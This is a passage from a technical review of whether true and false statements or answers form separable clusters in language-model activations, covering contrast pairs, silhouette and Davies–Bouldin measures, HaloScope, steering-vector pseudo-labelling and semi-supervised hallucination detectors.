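Negation causes a similar problem. In Vicidomini's mixture of affirmative and negated pairs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first direction was nearly the same as the polarity-dependent one, with a cosine of 0.959. Splitting the pairs along it would classify either the affirmative or the negated pairs correctly and the others backwards, so swapping the two labels wouldn't fix the errors.

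Schouten and Bloem found a different order in Llama-2-7B. They gave their method four versions of each city statement, with and without "not" and with the right or wrong country, and all six pairs they form. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether they were negated. The order therefore depends on the model, the layer or the method, but we can't tell which from these two studies because they differ in all three.

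### How much supervision a pair contains

Vicidomini states that his method finds a line through activation space without labels and needs only one bit of information to determine which end of the line is true. Each pair of statements contributes one difference d = ±(h_A − h_B), with the sign depending on which statement the researcher designates as true. The line follows the direction of greatest variance, which depends only on the sum of the products ddᵀ. Since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, swapping the labels within any pair does not change the line.

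In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC along this line for single held-out statements was 0.938 on the 45 pairs of common facts and 0.79 on CounterFact. Vicidomini repeated the common-facts analysis with labels swapped at random within pairs, choosing the best layer again each time. These 200 runs averaged 0.588, and none matched the result with the real labels.

Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.938 would put the means of single true and false statements about 2.2 standard deviations apart, with a dip of only 2 per cent between the two peaks. If the noise is independent, the differences between paired statements would form groups about 3.1 standard deviations apart, with a clear dip between them. The common facts may therefore form two groups when statements are paired but barely separate when they are not.

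Vicidomini doesn't call the method unsupervised, because someone had to write the pairs. To pair "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet", the writer has to know that exactly one of them is true. Arranging 1,000 statements in 500 such pairs reduces the number of unknown labels from 1,000 to 500. The yes-or-no pairs of Burns and colleagues give the same advantage without anyone knowing the answers, because "yes" and "no" can't both be right. They are therefore much more useful for questions that people can't answer.

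Labels can also enter less visibly. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in every dataset, and centring depends on this balance. Suppose that "yes" is right for 90 per cent of the questions, with means 2 standard deviations apart and independent noise as before. The raw differences are centred at +2 and −2 and average +1.6, so after centring the groups lie at +0.4 and −3.6. Dividing the points at zero then gives 65 per cent accuracy even along the correct direction, compared with 92 per cent when the answers are balanced and 90 per cent for answering "yes" every time.

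Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models with arithmetic solutions and with safe or malicious computer commands. Some of their training sets contained no malicious commands. The right answer is then the same for every pair, so centring removes it completely from the differences.

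Labels can also influence the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified arithmetic problems. They needed the answers to identify that layer. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this by using the last layer.

Canavan and colleagues also tested distractions closer to what real data might contain. In one dataset, each political statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about correctness. When features were added to arithmetic problems, the most prominent features reduced performance the most. No method was reliably accurate across all the tests, including methods based on prompting and on labels from easier tasks.

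A contrast pair therefore removes whatever affects both answers equally, but it can't remove a rival opinion about which answer is right. In the guarded diamond case, a researcher can easily write both answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?" But the answer a person watching the camera would give is also a "yes" or a "no", so subtraction doesn't remove it, just as it doesn't remove Alice's opinion.

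One reply is that a model may represent only a few such points of view, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues think a model represents many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps it predict text from the internet. They also doubt that more logical requirements would help the search much, since the beliefs of a consistent character would satisfy those too.

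## Do a model's own right and wrong answers form separate clusters?

Some of a model's wrong answers form a cluster apart from its right ones, but wrong answers that draw on what the model has learned about the question's subject mostly overlap with the right ones. The main evidence comes from models' own answers. Each question gives one activation, labelled by whether the model answered correctly. Researchers have measured how separate these groups are, rather than relying only on plots.

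### Two measures of cluster quality

The silhouette coefficient compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. If a(i) is the average distance from point i to the rest of its own group, and b(i) the average distance to the points of the other group, then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

The silhouette of a dataset is the average of s(i) over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means points are about as close to the other group as to their own.

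The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of the groups with the distance between their centres. For two groups it is

DB = (S₁ + S₀) / d,

where S₁ and S₀ are the average distances from each group's points to its centre, and d is the distance between the centres. Lower values mean better separation.

Suppose two right answers lie at 0 and 2 on a line and two wrong answers at 5 and 7. For the answer at 0, a is 2 and b is 6, so s is 0.67. For the answer at 2, a is still 2 but b is 4, so s is 0.5. The wrong answers have the same two values of s, so the average silhouette is 0.58. The centres are at 1 and 6 and each group has a spread of 1, so the Davies–Bouldin index is 2/5 = 0.4. If the right answers lay at 0 and 5 and the wrong ones at 2 and 7, the average silhouette would be −0.3 and the index 2.5.

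Neither measure tests for a density valley. If we split a single bell curve at its median, as in the example of taller and shorter adults, the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.55 even though there is no gap between them.

High dimension has the opposite effect and can hide a gap. Take two normal groups with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 4 apart along one of them. A boundary across that direction classifies 98 per cent of points correctly however many other dimensions there are, but the cluster measures change completely:

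| Dimensions | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 32 |

The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. The silhouette also depends on which distance is used. For activations of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance, so a silhouette of 0.20 with Euclidean distance becomes about 0.36 with cosine distance.

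A silhouette therefore needs a comparison. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports silhouettes of 0.12 to 0.32 for k-means clusters of activations, all higher than those of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. But k-means groups nearby points, so it would score higher than random partitions even on a single round blob. The paper also notes that the test doesn't identify what the clusters mean.

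### Errors that draw on the subject and errors that don't

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can be wrong. It may answer without having learned anything about the subject, as when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It may also misapply an association it has learned. For example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association correctly when asked where he studied, but wrongly when asked where he was born.

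Each prompt was an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", based on facts from Wikidata. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. A program compared the name in each answer with the reference, and another language model judged the cases this didn't settle.

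To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where P and Q are the predicted probabilities before and after blocking, and KL is the usual measure of how far one distribution departs from another. JS is 0 if the prediction doesn't change. A wrong answer counted as an "associated hallucination" if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and otherwise as an "unassociated hallucination". For LLaMA this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's numbers were similar.

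The table compares each kind of error with the correct answers. The probe column shows the AUROC of a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. The popularity column shows the AUROC from the person's monthly Wikipedia page views alone.

| Errors compared with correct answers | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin index | Probe | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated, LLaMA | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
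| Unassociated, Mistral | 0.327 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Associated, LLaMA | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Associated, Mistral | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The near-zero silhouette scores alone don't show that associated errors are inseparable from correct answers, because high dimensionality could produce the same scores. The probe results are better evidence, since an AUROC of 0.69 puts the two groups' means only 0.7 standard deviations apart under the normal model.

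Cheang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information that reaches the last token. When the model draws on the subject, information about that person moves the activation in a direction specific to them. Otherwise, the activation mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which many questions share. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 among unassociated errors and 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. The unassociated errors are therefore the most compact group, while the correct answers are widely scattered.

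These similarities are hard to reconcile with LLaMA's Davies–Bouldin index of 0.93. If all the activations had the same length, the index would be at least about 1.4, even if the two groups' averages pointed in opposite directions. The cluster measures may come from another layer or from activations reduced to fewer dimensions. The contrast between the two kinds of error is much too large to result from such a difference, but the values of 0.33 and 0.40 are not a safe benchmark for other studies.

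### Recall or truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. They trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions of the first kind. It refused 28 per cent of the questions behind associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised refusals of such questions to only 33 per cent.

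Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Information about the person can reach the last token only through attention, and unassociated errors are by definition those where blocking attention made less difference than average. Their last-token activations were therefore likely to contain less about the person. The researchers found the same contrast when they corrupted the activations at the name itself, but this support is less independent than they suggest, because those activations also affect the answer only through attention. The overlap between associated errors and correct answers is more informative, since a strong truth signal could have separated them even though both depend on information about the person.

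The cluster of unassociated errors might simply reflect how familiar a name is, whether or not the model recalls the fact in question. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94 per cent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34 per cent among those with the most. Page views alone separate these errors from correct answers nearly as well as the probe does. Comparing people with similar page views would help to distinguish familiarity from recall.

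The type of question could also contribute to the separation. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a detector can predict errors from the question's format or subject without learning anything about what the model knows. Cheang and colleagues pooled all four kinds of question when they computed their silhouettes. If the models got birth dates wrong more often than spouses, for example, differences between the prompts would help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

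None of these explanations supports the idea of a truth cluster, but one might still appear at a different token position. Cheang and colleagues read the activation just before the model answers, while Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the tokens of the answer itself. A model might recall "Chicago" in the same way for both questions about Obama and compute only afterwards that the answer is wrong for one of them. The overlap at the end of the prompt doesn't rule this out.

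Suppose the unassociated errors formed one perfect cluster and all other answers formed a second, the recall cluster. Giving each cluster its majority label would classify 89 per cent of LLaMA's answers correctly, compared with 71 per cent for calling every answer wrong. Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption could even hold, since most answers in the recall cluster are right. But 29 per cent of the answers in that cluster would be errors, and the method would label all of them as correct. For the most popular people, it would miss about three errors in ten.

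### Drawing on the subject is not knowing the answer

A model can make an associated error without having the right answer stored. For example, a model that has never learned where Obama was born could still answer "Chicago" because it associates him with that city. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors by whether the model has the required knowledge, and found that errors despite having it are common across models and datasets. Under its definitions, the "Chicago" answer would count as ignorance, while Cheang and colleagues would call it an associated error.

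This difference may explain why two findings seem to conflict. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also divides errors by whether the model can access the knowledge, and reports that detection methods struggle most when it can't. Cheang and colleagues found that errors without recall were the easiest to detect. Both findings can be true if many of the hard cases are confident associations about facts the model never learned.

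Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more directly whether models make errors despite knowing the relevant facts. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which of the two it was. They also asked about that fact separately for each person. Across eight settings of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, between 36 and 80 per cent of the errors came from models that had answered both of these separate questions correctly. Fame alone didn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was more famous.

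A probe of activations reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to these questions, or 0.73 where the model could recall both facts. Under the normal model, even 0.73 corresponds to means less than 0.9 standard deviations apart. Hu and colleagues based this probe on the one in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00.

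### Why supplied answers are easier to separate

In the quantised study, each benchmark supplied a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the models didn't write the answers themselves. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of each answer. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 items.

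The highest scores probably overstate how well the probes generalise. The synthetic dataset's 200 true statements draw on only 78 facts, so the same facts probably appear in both the training and test data. On HaluEval-QA, where a passage of evidence precedes the question, the probes reached at least 0.997, but a simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention already reached 0.87 to 0.94. A signal this early in the model could reflect the length or wording of the answers.

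On TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four datasets, the linear probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.914 at layer 13. The study describes the right and wrong answers as distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot of layer 14. Under the normal model, however, that AUROC would put the means 1.9 standard deviations apart, slightly too close to produce a dip between the two groups. The plot can't show whether there is a dip, because t-SNE evens out differences in density.

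The study chose layers for its plots using the distance between the centres divided by the average spread. If spread means average distance to the centre, this ratio equals 2 divided by the Davies–Bouldin index. The ratio was highest at layer 0 in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and not only on FEVER. At layer 0, the activation contains only the identity of the last token, and right and wrong answers overlap heavily. A researcher who picks the layer with the best cluster score can therefore end up with differences in vocabulary, while a probe finds truth in a middle layer with a lower score.

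Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, investigated why probes and cluster scores can disagree so much. They also used supplied answers, and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The direction between the average right and wrong activations accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total variance. If the two groups are equally large and equally spread out, this limits the silhouette to about 0.03. Yet a linear probe on all the coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.952. Removing the direction between the averages reduced detection to chance.

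Along that direction, the group means were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is too close to produce a dip between two normal distributions. But the groups weren't normally distributed, and some were nearly as flat as a uniform distribution, so only a histogram could show whether there was a dip.

Lee and colleagues also tested the direction on answers that a model generated itself. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, the direction computed from supplied answers separated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right and wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.477. A direction computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of −0.095. This was a small pilot with one model and one dataset, but it is a good reason not to treat clusters of supplied answers as evidence about a model's own answers.

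### Running k-means on several layers at once

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, ran k-means on activations from generated text. They gave models false claims with invented citations, such as one to a named journal, and used GPT-4.1 to label the hallucinated responses. In a check on another benchmark, GPT-4.1's labels were 75 per cent accurate.

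They reduced the activations to 100 principal components before clustering. They then scored each cluster by how far its percentage of hallucinated points was from 0 or 100, whichever was nearer, and chose the number of clusters that gave the lowest average score. This method uses the hallucination labels, which clustering was supposed to do without. It also favours many small clusters, since a cluster of one point always scores 0, the best possible score.

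Even with this help, the clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had a slightly higher share of hallucinated points. The points formed a horn shape that followed the model's layers, because Mao and colleagues had pooled activations from different layers.

The slightly higher share of hallucinated points in two clusters could come from the sampling. Each hallucinated response contributed only the five layers whose attention patterns correlated best with the hallucination labels, while every other response contributed all 32. If there were equally many hallucinated and other responses, a layer chosen for half the hallucinated responses would have 33 per cent hallucinated points, and a layer chosen for one in twenty would have 5 per cent. Clusters that grouped points by layer would then differ in hallucination rate even if the activations carried no information about truth. For the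 same reason, the lack of a clear pattern is only weak evidence against clusters within a single layer.

### Training a model to form clusters

Clusters can also result from training. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL, which changes part of one layer to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and called the question "known" if at least seven were right and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong. They read the activation at the last token of the question, so their groups reflect whether the model can answer the question, not whether a particular answer is true.

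Let v be the average activation for known questions minus the average for unknown ones. CASAL trains the layer to move each known activation by αv and each unknown one by −αv, minimising the squared distance to these targets. With α = 4, as in the main experiment, the two averages would be nine times as far apart if every activation reached its target.

On one test set, the share of unknown questions that Llama-3.1-8B tried to answer fell from 74 to 23 per cent, while its accuracy on known questions fell from 91 to 84 per cent. The silhouette score of the two groups, a measure of how separate they are, rose during training and correlated closely with the fall in attempted answers (R² = 0.945). Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works by sharpening the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't.

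The training can create a density valley without adding any information. A layer that could produce any output would minimise the squared error by moving each activation by α(2η − 1)v, where η is the probability that a question with that activation is known. Activations at the boundary, where η is 1/2, stay where they are, while those on either side move apart. For example, two equal normal groups with means two standard deviations apart form a single hump. After this shift, the density at the boundary falls to about a third of the peak, but the best possible accuracy is still 84 per cent, because questions on the wrong side of the boundary stay on that side and end up in the wrong cluster.

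## Do unlabelled activations improve a truth classifier in practice?

Unlabelled activations seem to improve some truth classifiers by a few points of AUROC, but these gains don't show that true and false answers form clusters, because the best-known method detects outliers and another uses labels to rearrange the activations before using any unlabelled ones. Most of this research is about models' own answers, which are easy to collect but hard to check.

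### HaloScope looks for outliers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from the answers that a deployed model gives to its users. They treat these as a mixture,

P = (1 − π) P_true + π P_hal,

where π is the share of hallucinated answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the activation fᵢ at the last token of each answer, at one layer, and subtract the average.
2. Find the top k singular vectors v₁ to vₖ of these activations, which for centred data are the top principal components, and their singular values σ₁ to σₖ.
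3. Give each answer a membership score, ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (fᵢ · vⱼ)².
4. Guess that answers scoring above a threshold T are hallucinated and the rest truthful, and train a small neural network on these guesses.

Because of the square in the third step, HaloScope labels answers at both ends of a direction as hallucinated and those in the middle as truthful, whereas a clustering method would put the two ends in different groups. Du and colleagues expect this to work because most answers are truthful, so the average lies close to them and the hallucinated answers lie farther out.

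Suppose truthful and hallucinated answers form two clusters whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart along v₁. If a fifth of the answers are hallucinated, the overall average is 0.8 standard deviations from the centre of the truthful cluster and 3.2 from the centre of the hallucinated one, so the score picks out the hallucinations. If half are hallucinated, both centres are 2 standard deviations from the average, and the score's AUROC is 0.5 even though the clusters are well separated. If four fifths are hallucinated, the score picks out the truthful answers instead.

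The score can also work where there is no valley. If both kinds of answer are normally distributed around the same centre but hallucinated ones are spread three times as widely, the combined distribution has a single peak, yet the AUROC is still arctan(3)/90° ≈ 0.80. HaloScope therefore relies on hallucinations standing out along prominent directions, and its success is not evidence for the cluster assumption.

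Du and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2-chat and OPT models. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer, according to a learned measure called BLEURT, was above 0.5. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| Dataset | Questions | HaloScope | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.786 | 0.680 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
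| CoQA | 7,983 | 0.764 | 0.747 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 3,696 | 0.940 | 0.804 |

The best alternative on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP was a version of CCS trained on the model's own answers. On the other two datasets, it was a measure of the similarity between repeated answers to the same question.

A classifier trained with the correct label for every answer reached an AUROC of 0.810 on TruthfulQA, only slightly above HaloScope's 0.786. But the test set had only about 204 answers, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.03. HaloScope's AUROC was 0.733 with 100 unlabelled answers, 0.755 with 500 and 0.786 with all 512. The last increase is about one standard error, and twelve extra answers are very unlikely to explain it, so these results are weak evidence of how much unlabelled data the method needs.

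HaloScope also uses some labels, because Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of singular vectors and the threshold on 100 labelled question–answer pairs. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026), which uses HaloScope as a baseline, also chooses the sign of the score on labelled data. The sign determines whether outliers are classed as hallucinated or truthful, and the example above shows that they can be either.

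A researcher could instead train a probe on those 100 labels. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) similarly trained a detector on 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated tokens from a model that answers questions about pictures. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.969 when trained on about 2,400 of each. That task may be easier than judging answers to trivia questions, but the result shows that 100 labels are sometimes enough for a good classifier. Du and colleagues compare HaloScope with a classifier trained on all the labels, but not with one trained on just the 100 they used.

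### Later tests of HaloScope

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every detector. Sharon Li, a co-author of HaloScope, also worked on the benchmark. HaloScope's average AUROC on the question-answering datasets was between 0.57 and 0.61 for the four main models, even though this version used training labels to choose the components, sign and threshold. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on labelled activations, averaged between 0.74 and 0.81. Perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the words in the answer, averaged between 0.67 and 0.76.

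Several differences could explain the drop. The benchmark uses newer models, averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer by default, and has GPT-4o-mini judge which answers are correct.

The results depend a good deal on how answers are judged. In *FLaG*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 100 answers by hand and found that BLEURT's labels matched the human ones on 65 per cent of them, while a large language model's matched on 99 per cent. When another group replaced BLEURT's labels with GPT-4o's, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.813 to 0.634 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.706 to 0.633 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. On science questions it fell for the LLaMA model but hardly changed for Qwen. Some of HaloScope's original success may therefore have come from features that predict similarity to a reference answer's wording better than they predict truth.

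### Steering answers into two groups

The GPT-4o comparison comes from Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, who start with a few labelled answers: 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of their other datasets. They feed each question and its finished answer back through the model, and at one layer they add the same learned vector v to the activation at every token:

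h ← h + λv.

The number λ sets the strength of the shift. At that layer, the shift moves every activation by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. Any new separation has to come from the later layers, which respond non-linearly to the shifted activations.

At the final layer, Park and colleagues rescale the last token's activation to length 1 and call the result r. They keep a prototype μ for each class, which is a running average of its activations, and compute

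p(truthful) = exp(κ μ_true · r) / [exp(κ μ_true · r) + exp(κ μ_hal · r)],

where κ controls how quickly the probability changes as r moves towards one prototype. Training adjusts v so that each labelled answer moves closer to its own prototype.

The second stage uses the unlabelled answers. The method gives each one a pseudo-label, a guess that training then treats as a label. It chooses the pseudo-labels that best fit the probabilities while keeping the share of truthful answers the same as in the labelled set. This is an optimal transport problem, which a fast iterative algorithm can solve approximately. The method then adds the 128 answers with the most confident pseudo-labels to the labelled set and trains again.

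Park and colleagues designed the vector to create groups, and their evidence suggests it does. In t-SNE plots of activations on TruthfulQA, truthful and hallucinated answers overlap heavily before steering and separate afterwards. Without the vector, prototypes based on the labelled answers gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.54. Adding unlabelled answers lowered the AUROC slightly on two datasets and raised it on the other two, to at most 0.57.

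Those near-chance results may exaggerate how much the original activations overlap. Each prototype starts at a random position and moves only 1 per cent of the way towards its class average at each of 20 updates, so it ends the first stage much closer to its random start than to the average. The unsteered activations did contain information about truth, since SAPLMA reached 0.782 on TruthfulQA from them, but SAPLMA used all the labels.

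With the vector in place, the unlabelled answers do help:

| Dataset | Few labels | Few labels and unlabelled answers | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Adding the unlabelled answers closes between half and three quarters of the performance gap between training with a few labels and training with all of them. This is unusually direct evidence that unlabelled activations can improve a truth classifier. But the second stage also adds 20 rounds of training, and because the prototypes move so slowly, the extra rounds might account for some of the gain. As with HaloScope, the reported number of labels excludes the 100 validation pairs that Park and colleagues used to choose the layer for each dataset.

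The gain doesn't require a density valley either. On TruthfulQA, about 95 per cent of the 128 selected pseudo-labels were correct, but these were only the most confident quarter of the unlabelled answers. Such a subset can be labelled accurately without clean clusters. Two equal normal groups with an AUROC of 0.81 form a single hump, yet the quarter of points farthest from the boundary would be on the correct side 91 per cent of the time.

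Pseudo-labels have to be fairly accurate to be useful. When Park and colleagues deliberately raised the share of wrong ones to 25 per cent, the AUROC fell to 0.813, about the same as with no unlabelled answers. On TriviaQA, the smallest selection contained no wrong labels, yet its AUROC of 0.783 was below the 0.808 from labelled answers alone. The most confident answers may be too far from the boundary to help locate it.

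Ye and colleagues had much less success with the steering vector. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.639 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.580 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though they report giving such methods all the labels. They judged answers more strictly, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Park and colleagues still got 0.872 for Qwen-2.5-7B with labels from GPT-4o. The two groups also used different versions of the models, and the method may be sensitive to tuning.

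### Other sources of pseudo-labels

Ye and colleagues think models make different kinds of error, so their own method, FLaG, assigns answers to 64 overlapping groups. It combines activations with word probabilities and learns a separate score for each group. In the semi-supervised version, 20 per cent of the training answers have labels. For each group, the method takes the 32 unlabelled answers that best fit that group and trains the scores so that the top fifth of these answers stay above the bottom fifth.

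That version had an average AUROC of 0.72 on the Llama model and 0.70 on the Qwen model, slightly above a linear probe trained on all the labels (0.71 and 0.68). The main comparison doesn't include FLaG trained on the same 20 per cent without unlabelled answers, so the advantage could come entirely from FLaG's richer inputs. The method assumes that its highest and lowest scores are in the right order, which doesn't require a valley between them.

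*CLOSE* (2026) trains without human labels to detect objects that a model mentions in a caption but that aren't in the picture. One of its signals is the distance between a word's activation and the subspace of the image's activations. In the deepest third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers, this distance had an AUROC of 0.72 over whole captions, but it hardly separated real objects from hallucinated ones among words at similar positions. Later words tend to lie farther from the image subspace, so grouping words by this distance would mostly group them by position. *CLOSE* keeps the signal because it helps when combined with others.

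*Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the cluster assumption, because it explicitly assumes that neighbouring statements tend to be similarly truthful. Its method connects statements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85, and trains a network that passes information between neighbours. But the embeddings come from BERT, a separate language model, so the results are about the text and not about what the generating model computed. The researchers also asked Llama 2 to write misleading statements for a multiple-choice exam, and these may differ in style from its true statements. The experiment doesn't test whether a few labels are enough, because it uses labels for 70 per cent of the statements.

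Unlabelled text can also be useful when the labels come from something other than the arrangement of the activations. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIND, which trains on a model's activations without manual labels. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, MIND averaged between 0.75 and 0.78 on question answering and beat SAPLMA on two of the four models. But in the tests in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), MIND mostly did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true. That paper's own method, which asks the model to check each statement and trains a probe on how uncertain the model is, was the most accurate on 15 of 18 sets of statements.

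*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) labels its data automatically, using text matching, similarity scores and a language model judge. The activations clustered only partially in PCA and t-SNE plots, but the probes still detected hallucinations well, so training on automatic labels doesn't seem to require distinct clusters.

*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), which studies models that call software tools, trains its probe only on labelled data. The probe then selects the model's most reliable answers to unlabelled instructions, usually those scoring above 0.9 or 0.95, and the model trains on them. The unlabelled data improve the model but don't change the probe.

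### Comparing error with and without unlabelled data

A direct test would train a classifier with and without unlabelled activations and plot the error of each version against the number of labels. Both versions would use the same labelled statements, layer and amount of training, and the label count would include any labels used for validation. The test would be repeated with many random choices of labelled statements, because with only ten labels the error can easily depend on which statements were chosen.

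The test needs both single-topic and mixed-topic data, because unlabelled activations that help when all the statements are about cities could make the classifier worse on mixed data, where activations cluster mainly by topic. Templates can easily produce thousands of such statements, so the test set could be large enough to measure a difference of one or two points.

Even a clear gain on both kinds of data could have a cause other than clusters. Unlabelled activations show how the coordinates vary together, which lets a probe give less weight to noisy ones. Suppose the true and false averages differ by 1.5 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, which have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within each group. If the groups are normally distributed, a probe along the line between the averages is right 56 per cent of the time. Using the covariance of unlabelled points to correct the direction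 raises this to 77 per cent. Yet the averages are only 1.5 standard deviations apart along the corrected direction, so the combined distribution still has a single peak.

A third curve could distinguish between these explanations. For this curve, the researcher would replace the unlabelled activations with random points from a single normal distribution with the same average and covariance. These points keep the directions of high variance but have no valley. If they help as much as the real activations, the valley isn't responsible for the gain.

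Nobody seems to have published this full comparison for truth. Park and colleagues compare results with and without unlabelled answers at only one number of labels per dataset, and they vary the number of labels only for the complete method. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* has a curve for labels alone, and Du and colleagues have one for the amount of unlabelled data. None of these studies compares single-topic with mixed-topic statements. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words would be enough to start with, since they are all labelled and a researcher can hide labels as needed.
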